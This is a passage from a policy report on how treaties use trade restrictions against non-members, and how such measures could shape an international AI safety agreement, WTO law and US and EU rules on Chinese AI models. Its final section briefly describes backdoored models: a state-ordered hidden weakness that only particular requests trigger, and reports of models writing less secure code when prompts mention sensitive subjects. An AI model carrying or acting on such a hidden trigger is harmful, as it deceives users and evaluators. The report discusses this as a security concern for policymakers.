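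The result was still incomplete. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. OPCW investigators later attributed other attacks to it, including one in Douma in 2018. Joining the treaty had also ended its trade ban on Syria, although other governments' sanctions continued.

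Kyl had predicted this difficulty too, objecting that the treaty set no automatic punishment for a member that cheated, beyond the loss of its privileges and a report to the United Nations. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. They did not recommend that governments act to keep certain chemicals and production equipment out of Syria until November 2023, a decade after it had joined. Barrett's advice that trade restrictions should cover members that cheat as well as non-members fits this case.

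As in Iraq, the biggest change in Syria followed the fall of the government. Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, and Una Jakob reports that the improving situation in Syria made exchanges at the OPCW less confrontational in 2025.

### The Basel Convention's large exception

The Basel Convention of 1989 governs shipments of hazardous waste between countries. On paper, it has one of the strictest rules on trade with non-parties in any treaty. A party may not export hazardous or household waste to a non-party or import it from one.

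Article 11 allows a party to trade with a non-party despite the ban, under a separate agreement that is no less environmentally sound than the treaty and takes developing countries' interests into account. This resembles a compliance exemption, but the governments that want to trade largely judge for themselves whether they have met the standard. De Anzizu considers this a weakness because the secretariat has no power to check such agreements, whereas the secretariat of the endangered species treaty has some control over non-parties' documents.

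The United States has benefited most from the exception. It signed the convention in 1990, and the Senate consented to ratification in 1992, but Congress has never passed the legislation to implement it. American companies trade hazardous waste with Canada and Mexico under agreements from 1986, and ship waste for recycling to other rich countries under OECD rules. These arrangements cover most of the partners American firms want, so the waste industry has had little reason to lobby Congress as the chemical makers did in 1997.

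New rules on plastic tested the arrangement. In 2019 the parties agreed to control most mixed or dirty plastic waste from January 2021, so the ban on trade with non-parties would also apply to it. The new controls did not cover clean, sorted plastic for recycling. The United States and Canada made a separate arrangement for plastic in October 2020. The United States also objected to copying the new controls into the OECD's rules, so OECD members could each decide how to treat mixed plastic.

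Elsewhere, the importing country has to enforce the ban. An American exporter that ships mixed plastic to a party that has no separate agreement with the United States breaks the treaty's rule but no American law, because the treaty does not bind the United States. The importing country's customs officers have to find the container and refuse it, and mixed bales can look much like sorted ones. Malaysia, a large buyer of American plastic scrap, went further in July 2025 and stopped importing plastic waste from countries outside the convention. If other buyers did the same, American recyclers would have a stronger reason to want ratification, but so far the ban has not brought the United States in.

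### Certificates for mercury and persistent pollutants

Two later treaties allow more trade with non-parties but require paperwork. The Minamata Convention on mercury lets a party export mercury to a non-party that has consented in writing and certified two things. The first is that the non-party has measures to protect health and the environment and to comply with the treaty's rules on storage and waste. The second is that the mercury will go only to a use the treaty allows for parties, or into safe temporary storage.

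A non-party that wants to sell mercury to a party must certify that the mercury does not come from a forbidden source, such as a new mine. A party can waive this requirement if it keeps comprehensive limits on its own mercury exports and manages imported mercury safely. It must then report the origin and quantity of its imports, and the treaty's compliance committee reviews the report.

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. Some are exempt for particular uses, and a party may export these to a non-party that certifies every year how it will use them. The non-party must also commit to limiting releases and handling stockpiles and waste properly. The exporting party must send the certificate to the secretariat within 60 days.

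These rules put little pressure on a government to join, since a non-party that signs the forms can keep trading. They may still improve how a non-party handles the chemicals, but nobody inspects it to see whether its certificate is true. The American record suggests that domestic law mattered more than either trade rule. The United States was the first country to join the Minamata Convention, in November 2013, because its government judged that existing law was enough to carry it out. It signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001 but has never ratified it, which would require Congress to change the law on chemicals and pesticides.

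### Why the results differ

These results depended on what each government would have had to give up, not just on the value of the trade. The American exports at risk in 1997 were worth less than 2 per cent of the electronics that South Korea exported in 1989, yet the United States joined the chemical weapons treaty and Israel did not.

In the ten-country example, once the other nine have joined, the last country gains by joining if its cost of restraint is below its own benefit plus the trade it would otherwise lose:

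c < b + 9t.

With b and t both equal to 1, the last country joins at any cost below 10. If the ban covers only a tenth of the trade, as a ban on a short list of chemicals might, t is 0.1 and the limit falls to 1.9. That was enough for the United States, whose extra cost was close to zero because it was already destroying its weapons. A government that sees a chemical arsenal as protection against its neighbours could put the cost at 20 or 50, and then even the broader ban would not persuade it to join.

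A large exception has the same effect as a narrow ban. If Article 11 agreements let a country keep nine-tenths of its waste trade, t again falls from 1 to 0.1. Closing the exception would restore the pressure on the United States, where the obstacles to joining are mostly legislative and commercial. It would do much less to sway a government with strong security motives, which Beijing may have if it sees frontier AI mainly as a source of military power.

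## Designs for trade measures in an AI safety agreement

No treaty yet restricts trade in AI with non-parties, but three proposals describe how one could. They differ on China's role. One gives China joint control from the start, another leaves open when it would join, and the third initially excludes it.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. The IAIO would check whether a country had put agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. Civil aviation and shipping have similar systems, and so does the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

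To be certified, a country might have to license each data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, each AI model whose training exceeds a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and each company that trains such models. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, as well as other goods developed using models from those countries. They could also require certification for buying chips, though certification would not guarantee a sale.

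The ban on goods made with uncertified AI would put the most pressure on a holdout, because its AI developers would lose business customers around the world. A carmaker that used an uncertified model to design a gearbox could no longer sell the car to members. But customs officers could not tell from inspecting the gearbox that the model had been used, and the ozone treaty's parties gave up on a similar rule for electronics cleaned with CFCs. Members could ask manufacturers to declare which models they used, much as fishing countries require catch documents, and then audit some of the declarations. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

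A country gains or regains access by passing the IAIO's assessment. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their AI companies for them, and it would help others build up their own regulators. The UN's aviation agency already helps national regulators in this way. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

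Countries with leading AI companies would inspect those companies themselves. This would keep foreign officials from seeing trade secrets, a risk that worried Dixie Chemical in 1997, but the IAIO would depend heavily on what each government reported, as the ozone treaty does.

The certification scheme covers only civilian AI. A government that values AI as a military asset should therefore find the scheme easier to accept, but could also escape the rules by moving a project under military control.

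### Making members enforce the ban

In the basic version of the IAIO, each country decides whether to ban imports from uncertified countries. A certified country could therefore keep buying cheap models from a holdout and leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which a country must write the import and export restrictions into its law before the IAIO will certify it.

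The ten-country example shows why this would help. Suppose nine countries are certified and one stays out. Each member loses 0.5 by cutting off the holdout, so it would rather keep trading. Under the stronger rule, a member that kept trading with the holdout would lose its certification, and therefore its trade with the other eight members, which is worth 8. The ozone treaty's compliance exemption had a similar effect, since Colombia had to apply the trade ban to other non-parties to qualify.

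The restrictions would already be in governments' laws, so governments would need political will to stop punishing an outsider, whereas normally they need it to start. Trager and colleagues report that this approach has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

The stronger version could also make the agreement fragile. If the United States left, the remaining members' laws would oblige them to stop importing American AI and everything made with it. Most would probably change their laws instead. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one key market could set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to its weaker form or ended it. They also expect the stronger version to be harder to launch, and suggest giving countries some lead time before the requirement applies.

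### Selling chips only to members

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities until they know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which is much more restrictive than the IAIO. Trager and colleagues would require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, while the MIRI draft would ban such training and monitor any above 10²². MIRI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train its R1 model.

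Parties would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. In return, sales of AI chips to them would be presumed approved, while sales to non-parties would be presumed denied.

The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips, which even parties to the treaty could buy only if its Executive Council agreed unanimously. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could supply itself for much longer.

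Outsiders could still rent chips located in member countries, where inspectors would check what they were doing. Scher and colleagues also mention banning the rental of chips to non-parties and banning non-parties' access to hosted models. The draft has no exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules, because Article I reserves ownership of potentially dangerous AI hardware for parties. A country regains access by joining and accepting inspection.

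MIRI's draft agreement makes the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. MIRI reasons that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries together to draw in nearly all the others, using economic sanctions where necessary and, as a last resort, other means of disrupting a dangerous project. The draft therefore offers no way of dealing with a refusal by the United States or China, the two countries whose participation matters most.

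Denying chips to outsiders may also become less effective over time. The institute cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and a holdout could train it on one twenty-seventh as many chips. The draft would ban some AI research to slow this trend, but the ban would not bind non-parties.

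### A coalition of democracies

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. Domestically, he wants outside experts to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block models that failed.

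He wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to increase as the coalition grows. For example, members might approve new medicines jointly so that patients in the coalition get AI-designed drugs sooner. The essay doesn't propose banning imports of outsiders' models or creating a body to judge whether a country qualifies.

Democracies would join first. Other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. But the standards go well beyond testing, since members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against government abuse of surveillance and autonomous weapons. These are worthwhile aims, but they make joining less attractive to an authoritarian government that might have agreed to safety tests alone.

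| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Countries that the IAIO certifies | Countries that join and accept inspection | Democracies, then others that meet the standards |
| What outsiders lose | Sales of AI and of goods made with it, perhaps chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment, perhaps rented computing and hosted models | Chips, chipmaking equipment and the coalition's other benefits |
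| How they regain access | Pass an assessment | Join | Meet safety and political standards |
| China's place | Founder or later entrant | Founder with a veto | Target of export controls, possibly a later entrant |

Trager and colleagues leave China's role open. They would let a small group of countries start the IAIO and expand it, but they also suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which would include China. Of the three designs, theirs seems the best suited to drawing China in, because it requires little beyond safety oversight. Amodei's seems the least suited, because he wants tighter chip controls on China now and his essay does not specify which safety steps by Beijing would justify loosening them.

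### What members could restrict

The proposals include both import restrictions, which limit what a non-participant can sell to members, and export restrictions, which limit what it can buy from them. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties used both.

| Restricted item | Works like | Who outside loses first | How members could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to outsiders' models | Import ban | Developers that charge for access | Block connections and payments |
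| Business use of downloaded weights | Import ban | Developers, but they lose no download fees | Audit the businesses |
| Products containing or made with outsiders' models | Import ban | Manufacturers in many industries | Inspect some products, require declarations for others |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Export ban | Developers and the state | Track shipments from a few suppliers |
| Access to members' own models | Export ban | Businesses and researchers | Check customers' identities |

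A ban on hosted access is the easiest import restriction to enforce, but customers could often download the same model and run it themselves. To prevent this, members would have to forbid the use of the weights, which are hard to trace. Such a rule would have the effect of an import ban, but it would regulate conduct inside members' own borders.

Product bans could do much more economic damage to a holdout. A ban on goods made with AI could affect industries at least as large as the electronics exports that South Korea had to protect when it joined the ozone treaty. It would also punish manufacturers that had no say in how developers test their models. A narrower ban could cover only products with a model installed, such as phones or robots, which inspectors could at least examine.

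Chips are easier to control than anything else on the list because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has little left to threaten, but it could offer to relax the restrictions as a reward. Chips need replacing every few years, so if a country broke its promises, members could stop supplying it and its stock would gradually become outdated.

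Members can cut off and restore access to their own hosted models within minutes. Cutting off access would keep outside developers from training their own models on the outputs, a practice known as distillation. But a company in Indonesia or Brazil that lost access to American models might switch to Chinese ones it could download for free, which would enlarge the market outside the agreement.

### What the shrimp rulings require

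WTO rules generally forbid members from banning each other's goods, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and conserving natural resources. The most relevant precedent for a conditional ban on AI is a WTO dispute over shrimp imports.

An American law of 1989 banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless the United States had certified the exporting country. To be certified, most countries had to require their trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, accepted the law's aim and general design but ruled against the way American officials applied it.

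The officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever their local conditions. They had concluded a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas without seriously trying to negotiate one with the four Asian complainants. According to the WTO, they had also given countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical help, money and more time to adapt, but had not offered the complainants the same.

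The United States then rewrote its guidelines to accept any programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. If a country seemed to fall short, officials had to explain why, suggest improvements and consider its reply. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body held that a country may make access to its market depend on such a standard, even one it set alone. The country must keep making serious efforts to reach an international agreement, but it need not have concluded one.

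Applied to AI, these rulings would let importing countries demand that Chinese tests catch dangerous abilities about as reliably as their own, but they could not insist that Beijing copy an American or European agency. Before imposing a ban, they would need to explain what the Chinese tests lacked and seriously try to negotiate. If they gave friendly countries technical help or two years to adapt, they should offer China the same.

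The 1998 ruling also exposes a weakness in certifying only countries. American officials had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the trawlers used approved devices, and the Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles. An IAIO member would face the same objection if China's lack of a certificate led it to refuse a Chinese model that had passed every test. Trager and colleagues could reply that safety depends on continuing supervision that only a government can enforce, including protection of the weights against theft. American aviation officials likewise assess a foreign government's ability to oversee its airlines. This defence is reasonable for hosted models that a developer keeps changing, but weaker for fixed, published weights that an importing country can test for itself.

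### How a compliance exemption helps

The turtle law relied on an exception for measures "relating to" the conservation of natural resources. An AI safety ban would more likely depend on the exception for protecting human life or health, which covers only measures that are "necessary". To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how severely it restricts trade, and ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

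Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, is less confident about the EU's AI Act and considers necessity the biggest hurdle to justifying it. Because the Act can keep a system off the market entirely, the EU would have to show that the benefit is substantial and that no milder option exists. China could likewise argue that an import ban is unnecessary, and testing each model would be an obvious milder option.

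Exempting non-members that comply addresses much of this, because the ban then restricts less trade without reducing safety. It also makes it harder to argue that members are using the ban to force a government to sign a treaty. The MIRI draft is weak here because it shuts out non-members even if they comply. The IAIO would do better if it certified non-members.

Exempting individual models would strengthen the legal case further, but it would let Chinese companies keep their foreign customers without any commitment from Beijing. As a compromise, members could admit tested models for two or three years while they negotiated with the Chinese government. The developers would still have a stake in the outcome, but the Appellate Body's reasoning suggests that ending the arrangement for models that still passed the tests would be hard to defend.

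International standards would help too, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on them. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to supply these standards. Members would also need to hold their own developers to the same tests.

### Are model weights goods or services?

The WTO covers goods under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and services under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Which agreement applies to AI depends on how the seller delivers it. Sekine treats a robot with a built-in model as a good and an AI system that supplies information directly as a service. By that reasoning, chips are goods and hosted access to a model is a service.

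Downloaded weights are harder to classify as goods or services. They resemble music, which a company can sell on a disc or send over the internet, and WTO members have never agreed on how to classify such products. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that classifying generative AI generally as goods is untenable and starts from the rules on services.

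Whether an AI model counts as a good or a service matters because the GATT's ban on import restrictions covers goods in general, whereas a country must open a services market only where it has promised to. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* explains that governments made these promises sector by sector, using a classification from the trade talks that created the WTO. Those talks ended in 1994, long before anyone sold access to a language model. A government that wanted to ban Chinese models could argue that it had never promised to open that market. If it had promised, it would need one of the GATS exceptions, which cover public order, health, privacy and safety, among other things, and are subject to much the same necessity test as the GATT's.

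Chander's *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) argues that trade law covers AI, which some people question, and that governments should regulate foreign AI. It is also unclear whether a free download counts as trade. Members would be wise to draft an agreement that satisfies both sets of rules.

### The national security exception

A government can also defend a ban on national security grounds. The GATT and the GATS let a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself when this exception applies. Every WTO panel that has considered the question disagrees, according to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a 2024 article by the law firm Akin Gump.

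The first of these rulings came in 2019, after Russia blocked the transit of goods from Ukraine. Thompson Hine's *WTO Dispute Settlement Panel's Decision to Rule on National Security Exception* (2019) reports that the panel claimed the power to review Russia's defence but accepted the defence because the two countries were in conflict. Sekine notes that the panel thought an emergency could include heightened tension or crisis, but not ordinary political or economic differences.

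The United States has fared worse. In December 2022, panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs*. Another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. Washington had cited the erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and human rights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*. The panel did not think the situation serious enough to count as an emergency, though Sekine points out that it did not rule out emergencies unrelated to defence.

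A panel might well treat competition over AI as an ordinary difference between rivals. A major cyberattack that investigators traced to a foreign AI programme would make a stronger case for an emergency. Basing the ban on a United Nations obligation would avoid the need to prove one, but that would probably require a Security Council resolution, which China could veto.

If a panel accepted that an emergency existed, the details of the ban might matter less. In *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024) criticise recent panels for focusing more on when a government may act than on what it does. The security exception is therefore more useful than the health exception for defending an origin ban. But a government that relied on it would have little legal reason to offer the other side a way to end the ban, so the ban would probably not work as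 an inducement.

### Rulings without appeals

Winning a case at the WTO may no longer achieve much. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for six years. With nobody to hear appeals, a government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this with the steel rulings, and World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* reports that it was still defending its steel tariffs on security grounds in 2026.

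Countries still bring cases to the WTO. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that members considered the request on 24 November. A panel's findings can embarrass a government and help the other side in negotiations, but if the loser appeals, the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

The WTO's effect on AI trade measures would depend on who imposed them. The European Union and China belong to a group of WTO members that have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration, so China could obtain a final ruling against a European ban on its models. The United States has not joined, so it could ban Chinese models, lose before a WTO panel and keep the ban in place.

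This gives Washington more freedom, but it also removes a limit on Beijing's response. Authorised retaliation may not exceed the harm the ban has done, but a Chinese government with no prospect of a final ruling might retaliate without authorisation, and could choose much larger targets than the trade in AI models. That would raise the tipping point, and countries that trade heavily with China would have more reason to wait before joining, even if they thought the safety standard sensible.

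## Existing restrictions on Chinese models and whether safety commitments can lift them

Most American companies can legally use Chinese AI models. As of early December 2026, federal statutes ban them from defence and intelligence systems and some contractors' work. Officials and members of Congress have floated wider restrictions since the release of Kimi K3, but these remain proposals. The European Union does not ban Chinese models as such, but its AI Act sets requirements for every developer that offers a general-purpose model there.

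| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a Chinese developer could do to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in US defence and intelligence systems | Law | Nothing |
| Extension of the defence ban to other Chinese developers | The law permits it | Persuade the Secretary of Defense that its AI poses no security risk |
| Entity List (a trade blacklist) | In force for Zhipu, discussed for others | Ask officials to remove it |
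| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Discussed | Help hosts guarantee the model's security |
| Public disclosure by American users | Discussed | Nothing |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened | Stop copying American models |
| Bars on federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two House committees | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act | Law | Meet the requirements |

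### What American law forbids

The main American ban is in the defence authorisation act for 2026, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of all AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer. Contractors also may not use this AI in their work for the department. The ban covers any company in which High Flyer owns at least 20 per cent, even indirectly. It also covers "successor" AI, so DeepSeek could not escape the ban by releasing a safer model.

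For developers other than DeepSeek and High Flyer's affiliates, the act only required the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against AI that he judged a risk to national security. If he issues it, contractors must comply too. Some guides describe a broader ban than the act contains. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the ban as covering AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) gives a similarly broad definition.

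He can waive the ban for research, national security testing, military operations or mission-critical work. These grounds all depend on why the department needs the model, so a developer cannot earn a waiver by testing its models more carefully. A separate section of the act requires the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from intelligence systems. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and Australia and Taiwan adopted similar bans for their governments.

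The rest of the federal government has more freedom. In September, Reuters found that a government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of the Axios report, lists options officials had considered the previous year, which were additions to the Commerce Department's Entity List, security warnings to businesses, and an order making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches. Commerce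 had also circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models. All of these stalled because other officials feared they would harm innovation, but several of the objectors have since left.

The Entity List is poorly suited to this purpose because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading published weights sends the company nothing. Just Security calls imposing export controls on imports a puzzling idea. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has been on the list since January 2025 and still publishes powerful open-weight models that Americans can download. Axios's sources nevertheless expected a listing to cut off American access in practice. That could happen if cautious lawyers told their companies to avoid a listed developer altogether.

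A listed company can ask to be removed, but the officials who decide must agree unanimously, and they consider American security and foreign policy interests. Reuters reported in June that Washington had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although officials had flagged them as security risks (Malay Mail, 2026). Relations between the two governments, rather than its safety practices, thus seem to have protected DeepSeek.

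The proposal to make hosts liable is closer to a conditional ban. A cloud company that had to guarantee a model's security would want evidence from the developer, and a developer that supplied that evidence might keep its American customers. But if no host could honestly give such a guarantee, the proposal would amount to a ban.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The advisory bans nothing, but in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the administration could sanction companies guilty of intellectual property theft by distillation. A developer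 could avoid that penalty by ending the copying, without running any safety tests.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. The rule would treat a carefully tested Chinese model the same as an untested one, unless companies also had to disclose test results.

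On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they made 12 recommendations. The recommendations, none of which is law, include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would also cover government systems and allow only narrow waivers.

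The committees' chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Better American models could reduce reliance on Chinese ones without a ban, but they would not change how Chinese developers test their own.

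### How Washington could ban more

The Commerce Department could use a 2019 executive order to impose a wider ban. The order lets it block transactions in information technology from countries that the government calls foreign adversaries, including China. In January 2025, Commerce used this power to ban certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year for software and the 2030 model year for hardware.

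The car rule is mainly an origin ban, but companies can ask Commerce to authorise a particular transaction and propose ways to reduce the risk. Under a similar AI rule, Commerce could authorise models that passed agreed tests, which would make it a conditional ban. The car rule also exempts most open-source software, so Commerce would have to drop or narrow that exemption for an AI rule to cover published weights.

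Commerce's power rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Just Security reports that officials also floated a new emergency declaration aimed at Chinese models. But the act exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Companies that use open-weight models could argue that published weights, which are files of numbers, are also information.

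A new statute could avoid that exception but would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American appeals courts have treated source code as a form of expression, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political publications from abroad. A ban on downloading or sharing weights would restrict American researchers who study and modify them as well as the Chinese company that published them.

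The government could reply that weights mostly serve to run a model rather than express ideas, since hardly anyone can read them. Courts have not settled the question. The Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok in January 2025, but the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and weights running on an American company's own computers need not send anything to China. A ban on commercial hosting would be easier to defend than a ban on publication. A ban on government purchases would be easiest to defend, because the government can generally choose what software it uses.

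### The European Union's conditions

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a conditional ban on AI models. Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These rules apply to French and Chinese developers alike, but companies outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

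Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. A model's total size doesn't show whether it crosses the threshold, because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.

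Developers that publish their weights under a free and open licence need not prepare most of the documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the European Commission's guidelines, licences that require large commercial users to make a separate deal do not qualify for this exemption. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences contain such terms, so developers using them may have to meet all the basic duties.

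The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office could be difficult, and an order to withdraw a model would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

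A voluntary code of practice gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025, but the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Meta also refused to sign, so it was not only Chinese developers that stayed out. Developers that do not sign must still obey the act and can show that they do so in other ways.

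DeepSeek's privacy disputes suggest how a Chinese developer responds to regulatory pressure. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered its service blocked. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app the following month, and the app returned to stores in April after the company revised its privacy policy. The Korean case shows that a Chinese AI company will change its conduct to regain a market, at least when the change costs little. Neither case concerned dangerous abilities, which would cost much more to test for and control.

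### Is there a regime to join?

A Chinese developer can comply with the AI Act without its government's involvement. The United States offers no equivalent route. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

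The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. All six companies are American. Moonshot could adopt the same four layers, but this would not qualify it for anything. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the law could let foreign developers sell in the United States on the same terms. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, was still waiting for a committee session in late August (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

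The administration also has a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release powerful models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after release, and that officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. A source told Axios that China does not care about being in the government's "good graces". That may be true, but the government has not offered Chinese developers anything more concrete, such as access to federal contracts.

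Officials can test Chinese models without an agreement. In July the American and British government testing institutes jointly found that the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The finding concerned the model's abilities, not its safeguards, and no rule made Moonshot's access to the American market depend on the result.

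The Chinese government has even less to join. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The agreement offers Beijing no terms for taking part, whereas outsiders in ozone and fisheries knew which rules they had to follow to get their trade back.

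### The security case for banning by origin

Supporters of origin bans mainly worry about who controls the developer. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so Beijing could order a developer to hide a weakness in its model. Testers might never find the weakness if only particular requests triggered it. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That behavior could be an accident of training, but an ordinary coding test would miss it either way.

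The committees also warn against repeating the experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Replacing a model could be harder, because companies adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

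Dependence on Chinese models is a danger even if they contain no hidden weakness. The committees report that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Once American businesses relied on Chinese models, China could raise prices or withhold new versions, even if the models were certified as safe.

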